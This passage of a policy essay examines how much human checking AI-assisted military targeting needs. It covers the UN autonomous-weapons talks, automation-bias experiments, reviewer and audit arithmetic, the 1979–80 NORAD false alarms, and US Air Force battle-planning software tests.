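States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, they endorsed non-binding principles, one of which is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* later set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement.

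An expert group drafted possible elements of an agreement. A 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American preference for "judgement" with other states' preference for "control". "Context-appropriate" leaves open much the same question as "appropriate" does in the Pentagon's directive. Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the human role in a September statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

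The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. More than 100 states had pushed for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block this, and the talks ended on 21 November without a negotiating mandate.

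The members instead agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will continue until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States as well as Russia.

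Even a binding treaty might not cover a system like Lavender, because these talks concern weapons that can engage a target without a person's intervention. States discussed the wider military use of AI in separate UN exchanges in June. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for those meetings, describes how militaries are using AI to help choose targets, decide what kind of force to use and estimate the likely harm to civilians.

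### The dispute over a fixed minimum

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed some of the most specific limits. In 2021, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on those that target people. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians were present. The proposal would also limit how long, where and on what scale these weapons operate, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control.

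The American government argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that no "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgement should apply in every context, and that computers may perform some functions better than people. The strongest example is missile defence, where waiting ten seconds for approval can let a missile through. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which is generally wary of these weapons, accepts that there is a serious case for AI-enabled autonomy because no human team can process information at the same speed or scale. It objects to extending autonomous targeting from tightly limited air defence to cities and ground combat, because the newer software may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in its training.

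The missile-defence argument works against a rule that a person must approve every shot, but less well against most of the Red Cross's proposals. Before any missile appears, a commander can restrict a battery to ballistic missiles within a set area and for a set number of hours. The crew can then let the battery fire automatically within those limits. The requirement that no civilians be present would be harder to meet for a battery that defends a city or operates under an airline route.

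The argument that checking puts lives at risk is weakest for fixed targets that planners have had on file for years. Comparing such a target with a recent photograph rarely leads to deaths, although delaying the opening attack of a war could give an enemy time to move missiles or aircraft. Mobile launchers are the hardest case because one may drive away or fire at a town while an analyst looks for a second source. A rule that required 15 minutes of checking would sometimes protect the driver of a truck mistaken for a launcher, but it would also sometimes let a real launcher's crew escape or fire.

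Supporters of a flexible standard can reasonably argue that no treaty can set the right number of minutes for a check in all these cases. But a standard that always depends on context is hard to enforce, because an officer can nearly always cite some circumstance to justify a shorter check.

A fixed rule would be more useful if it required evidence about the target, such as a recent independent source, and a written reason from any officer who goes ahead without it. Requiring only a person's approval would have changed nothing in the reported reviews of Lavender's targets, which took about 20 seconds and already included that approval. A longer minimum time might only have made reviewers wait before they approved the same names. If the log recorded the evidence or the written reason, an investigator could see whether an officer had checked the target and, if not, ask about the reason.

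## How much human checking is enough

Asking for fresh evidence or a written reason before a strike takes time, and how many errors it removes depends partly on how well people recognise a wrong recommendation. Researchers have tested this mostly with volunteers and simulated targets, and more recently with cadets and working specialists.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or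 wrong at random.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these three figures measure reliance on the advice, not errors.

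Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the modelled rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

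Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI helped the cadets resist bad advice. But the cadets were also far better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Guessing would have got 50 per cent. The researchers' analysis adjusts for practice scores, but people who are nearly guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The experiment is fairly good evidence that cadets resist bad advice better than civilians, but weak evidence about why.

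It also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. However, their analysis includes 516 trials, which is nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

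Bad advice did much more damage in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67 per cent in an online one with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

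These participants could not look at the symbol again, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. That may explain much of the difference, though the people and tasks also differed. In the laboratory, initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 among participants who deferred to the robot and 66 among those who kept their original answers. An officer who sees only a finished symbol is in a situation more like that of the drone volunteers than that of the cadets.

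The checker's motivation matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used specialists on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In a 2,784-person experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Targeting software that requires one click to approve and a page of typing to reject would create the same problem.

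### Time pressure, experience and rare errors

Specialists also follow bad advice, though less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their overall accuracy, but they abandoned correct assessments for wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7 per cent. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

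Half of the images had a time limit, which did not make these reversals more frequent but did make the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people under time pressure relied more on automation in some earlier studies and less in others. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because its harder rounds combined shorter times with more hidden features.

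One way to measure reliance is the weight of advice:

Weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who starts at 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 50 per cent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That weight is sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good, and Rosbach's experts came fairly close to it. A person reviewing a target cannot compromise like this, because the only options are to strike or not to strike.

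Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If 15 of every 1,000 proposed targets contain a visible mistake, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target will encounter one about every 22 minutes. If only one in 1,000 does, the reviewer will encounter one about every five and a half hours.

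A commander could plant known errors among the real records and count how many a reviewer rejects. The planted errors would give reviewers a reason to keep looking, and the count would measure how well they catch errors. But a precise estimate needs many planted records. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. Someone must also make sure that no planted record reaches a live strike list.

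### Explanations and confidence labels

In the aircraft experiment, some recommendations came from an adviser with "extensive testing and training" and others from one still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for the first kind of adviser and 4.6 per cent for the second. The civilians barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, and in real life it might be. But in the experiment both advisers were equally likely to be wrong, so relying on these descriptions could not have made the cadets more accurate.

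Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a system's output independently.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how easily a good argument sways experts. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. At several points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

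Neither option was wrong, so these specialists were not making errors. But the result makes it harder to rely on written reasons as evidence that an officer thought independently, because the officer may have taken the logged reason from the machine. Logging which evidence the officer opened would leave less room for borrowed arguments. The officer could also record a judgement before seeing the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as a period of deliberation before the advice appears, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such techniques reduced overtrust.

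### A second reader or a second source

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets and 30 are wrong. A careful reader could find 15 of the mistakes from the record, for example where the coordinates do not match the description. In the other 15 cases, the record is consistent but false, like the entry for the school at Minab.

Suppose a list contains 30 wrong targets, and the errors in 15 of them are visible in the record. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the visible errors removes 12 wrong targets and leaves 18. A second reviewer who reads the same record and catches the same share removes, on average, 2.4 of the remaining three visible errors and leaves 15.6 wrong targets. More readers of that record cannot bring the total below 15. If a fresh independent source replaces the second reviewer and exposes 80 per cent of all remaining errors, only 3.6 wrong targets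 are left.

This assumes that the second reader is as alert as the first. A reader who knows that a colleague has already approved the target may catch fewer errors.

Each check will also reject some valid targets. Suppose each reader wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them and checking against the fresh source wrongly rejects 5 per cent, perhaps because a new photograph is ambiguous. A reader takes 20 seconds per target, and checking against the fresh source takes 30 minutes.

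| Checks | Wrong targets left | Valid targets rejected | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| One reader | 18 | 19 | 6 |
| Two readers of the same record | 15.6 | 38 | 11 |
| One reader and a fresh source | 3.6 | 67 | 490 |

Spending 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets takes under six hours, while 30 minutes on each takes 500. The table's last figure is slightly lower because the reader has already removed some targets. Removing the next few errors takes less time with a second reader, at about two hours per error, than with the fresh source, at 34. But a third reader would need about 11 hours per error and a fourth about 54, because so few visible errors would be left.

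Checking a fresh source prevents 12 more wrong strikes than using a second reader, but it also rejects about 28 more valid targets. On these numbers, it is worth the labour if one wrong strike is worse than losing two or three valid targets. Some of the loss is only a delay, because a planner can send a rejected target back for more work.

The force could cut the labour by checking the riskiest records first. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 records are old and contain 12 of the 15 hidden errors. Checking only those 200 against the fresh source would take about 100 hours and should find nearly ten of the errors.

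### What an audit can rule out

A commander who cannot recheck every target can check a random sample, but a list can contain many errors even if the sample contains none. If a fraction p of a long list is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen records contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 60 records and an error rate of 4.9 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. Finding no errors in 60 records therefore rules out only error rates above about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A list of 1,000 targets could still have about 50 wrong.

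If a sample of n records contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Auditors need about 300 records without an error to bring that limit down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. In the example above, where 3 per cent of the targets are wrong before any review, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about one time in six.

The auditors also need a source that the original reviewers did not use. After the first reader has finished, 18 wrong targets remain, but only three have errors visible in the record. Auditors who only reread 60 of the records would have a more than 80% chance of finding no errors, and might conclude that the reader had done an excellent job. A proper audit takes 30 minutes per record, so auditing 60 records would take 30 hours and auditing 300 would take 150.

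### The missile-warning false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Independent sources ended several false alarms in the American missile-warning system. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected readings from satellites that detected the heat of a launch and radars that tracked the missile. Its computers processed the readings and sent the results to other command posts, including the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

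On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test entered NORAD's live system, and screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, on the calls to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. The first was about 250 missiles and the second about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a satellite check came six minutes into the alarm.

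A second officer looking at the same screen might well have also believed that an attack was under way, since the test was meant to resemble one. The satellites and radars were a good check because the test data had not passed through them.

A 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused the next year's alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The command's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and ordered bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution.

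The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains why all the command posts rejected the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues were available only because the chip failed at random. If it had sent every post the same data showing a plausible attack, only the sensors would have revealed the error. The satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to each command post, so officers could compare it with NORAD's processed version.

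Engineers changed the software to recognise the fault if it recurred. It did on 6 June, but the change "did not immediately identify" the error, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The bomber crews started their engines a second time.

The Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers. NORAD installed a display that let its staff see the messages it was sending, which they previously could not do. It also built a separate site for testing software to keep simulated attacks out of the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

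Between January 1979 and June 1980, the officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, to discuss detections that might have been threats. All this practice at doubting their screens probably made them harder to fool than a crew that had never seen a false track. But Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, Stanford professor Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the sensors would also have detected a real launch.

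The first responses were also reversible. Starting a bomber's engines protected it while officers checked the warning, and they could order the crew to shut down if the warning was false. A launched missile could not have been recalled. These precautions still carried some risk, because Soviet officers might have seen them and raised their own alert.

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop usually have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American launch to be false. Petrov is a risky model for a procedure, because a procedure cannot depend on the right person being on duty. The 1980 rule was less demanding, since the officer only had to compare two displays.

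### Matching the check to the time and the harm

The checks needed for a system that accepts whatever data it receives depend on how much time there is before firing and how much harm a wrong shot could do. Any check that takes longer than the time available has to happen beforehand.

The balance of harm can be put roughly into a formula. Let p be the chance that the target is false, H the deaths from firing at a false target, and L the deaths from holding fire against a real one. Firing causes fewer expected deaths only if

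p < L / (L + H).

If a real missile would kill 30 people and a wrong shot would kill a crew of two, firing makes sense until the chance of error reaches 94 per cent. If the wrong shot would hit an airliner with 150 people on board, the limit is 17 per cent. These limits are only a guide to where checks are most valuable. They do not replace the legal duty to verify a target, and a crew with seconds to act will rarely know the chance of error.

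| Time before firing | Few friendly or civilian lives at risk | Many at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Automatic fire within a set area and period, after alignment and clock tests | No automatic fire unless an outside source has confirmed that the area is clear |
| Minutes | A person reviews each target and the readings behind it | The reviewer also consults an independent source before firing |
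| Days or longer | Review of each target, expiry dates on records and a sample audit | A fresh independent source for every target |

Of the checks listed, alignment tests give the most protection for the time they take. Such a test could have exposed the radar error behind the loss of Flight PS752. It takes a few minutes and guards against the same error for every later target, but the crew needs to repeat it whenever the equipment moves or restarts.

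If records had an expiry date, planners could not use an expired record until somebody had rechecked it, as with a flagged one. How long a record should last depends on how quickly the facts change. If 2 per cent of one type of building change use each year, about 10 per cent of the records will be wrong after five years. Keeping that below 1 per cent would require a check every six months. Few agencies could check every building in a country that often, but they could check the ones on a strike list.

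Refusing automatic fire has the most serious drawbacks of the choices, but closing the airspace would reduce them. With no airliners overhead, the battery falls in the left-hand column and can fire automatically with much less risk. If the airspace has to stay open, the battery needs a live link to air traffic control before it goes on duty, since nobody will have time to set one up during an attack.

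Human checks don't work without suitable procedures and training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that organisations can use similar technology very differently. It concludes that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error, and recommends reviewing procedures whenever the technology changes.

### Would better automation do more?

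Some recent tests suggest that money for extra reviewers would be better spent on software. In 2025, the US Air Force had people and software produce battle plans in a series of experiments called DASH. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third experiment, the software took less than a minute and 97 per cent of the best systems' plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. If reviewers are also wrong about half the time, they could easily make good plans worse.

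That comparison sets the best software against typical human performance. In the second experiment, software generated ten options in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's options were not viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example, an infrared-guided weapon chosen for cloudy weather. Breaking Defense (2026) calls the third experiment's results a stark contrast to such tests. The software may well have improved, but the organisers had not fully built weather into the third simulation, and people added its effects by hand.

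More importantly, these experiments tested the plans, not whether the data behind them was correct. In the second experiment, the teams chose weapons for targets that somebody had already identified, so an otherwise sound plan for striking the wrong building could pass as viable.

The objection is still partly right. Suppose better software reduces the 30 wrong targets in the earlier example to ten, five of them visible. Because errors are rarer, reviewers may become complacent and catch only 40 per cent of the visible ones. That would leave eight wrong targets, compared with 18 for the old software and an alert reviewer. Keeping worse software would be justified only if human vigilance were much more valuable than the experiments suggest.

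However, better software that reads the same record has the same limit as extra readers. If it caught every visible error in the original list, 15 wrong targets would remain. Software would help most by speeding up the independent check. If it could fetch a recent image of each site and mark what had changed, an analyst might need two minutes per target instead of 30, and checking 1,000 targets would take 33 hours instead of 500. The force would still need to audit a sample against a source the software had not used, or it would not know how many errors the software had missed.
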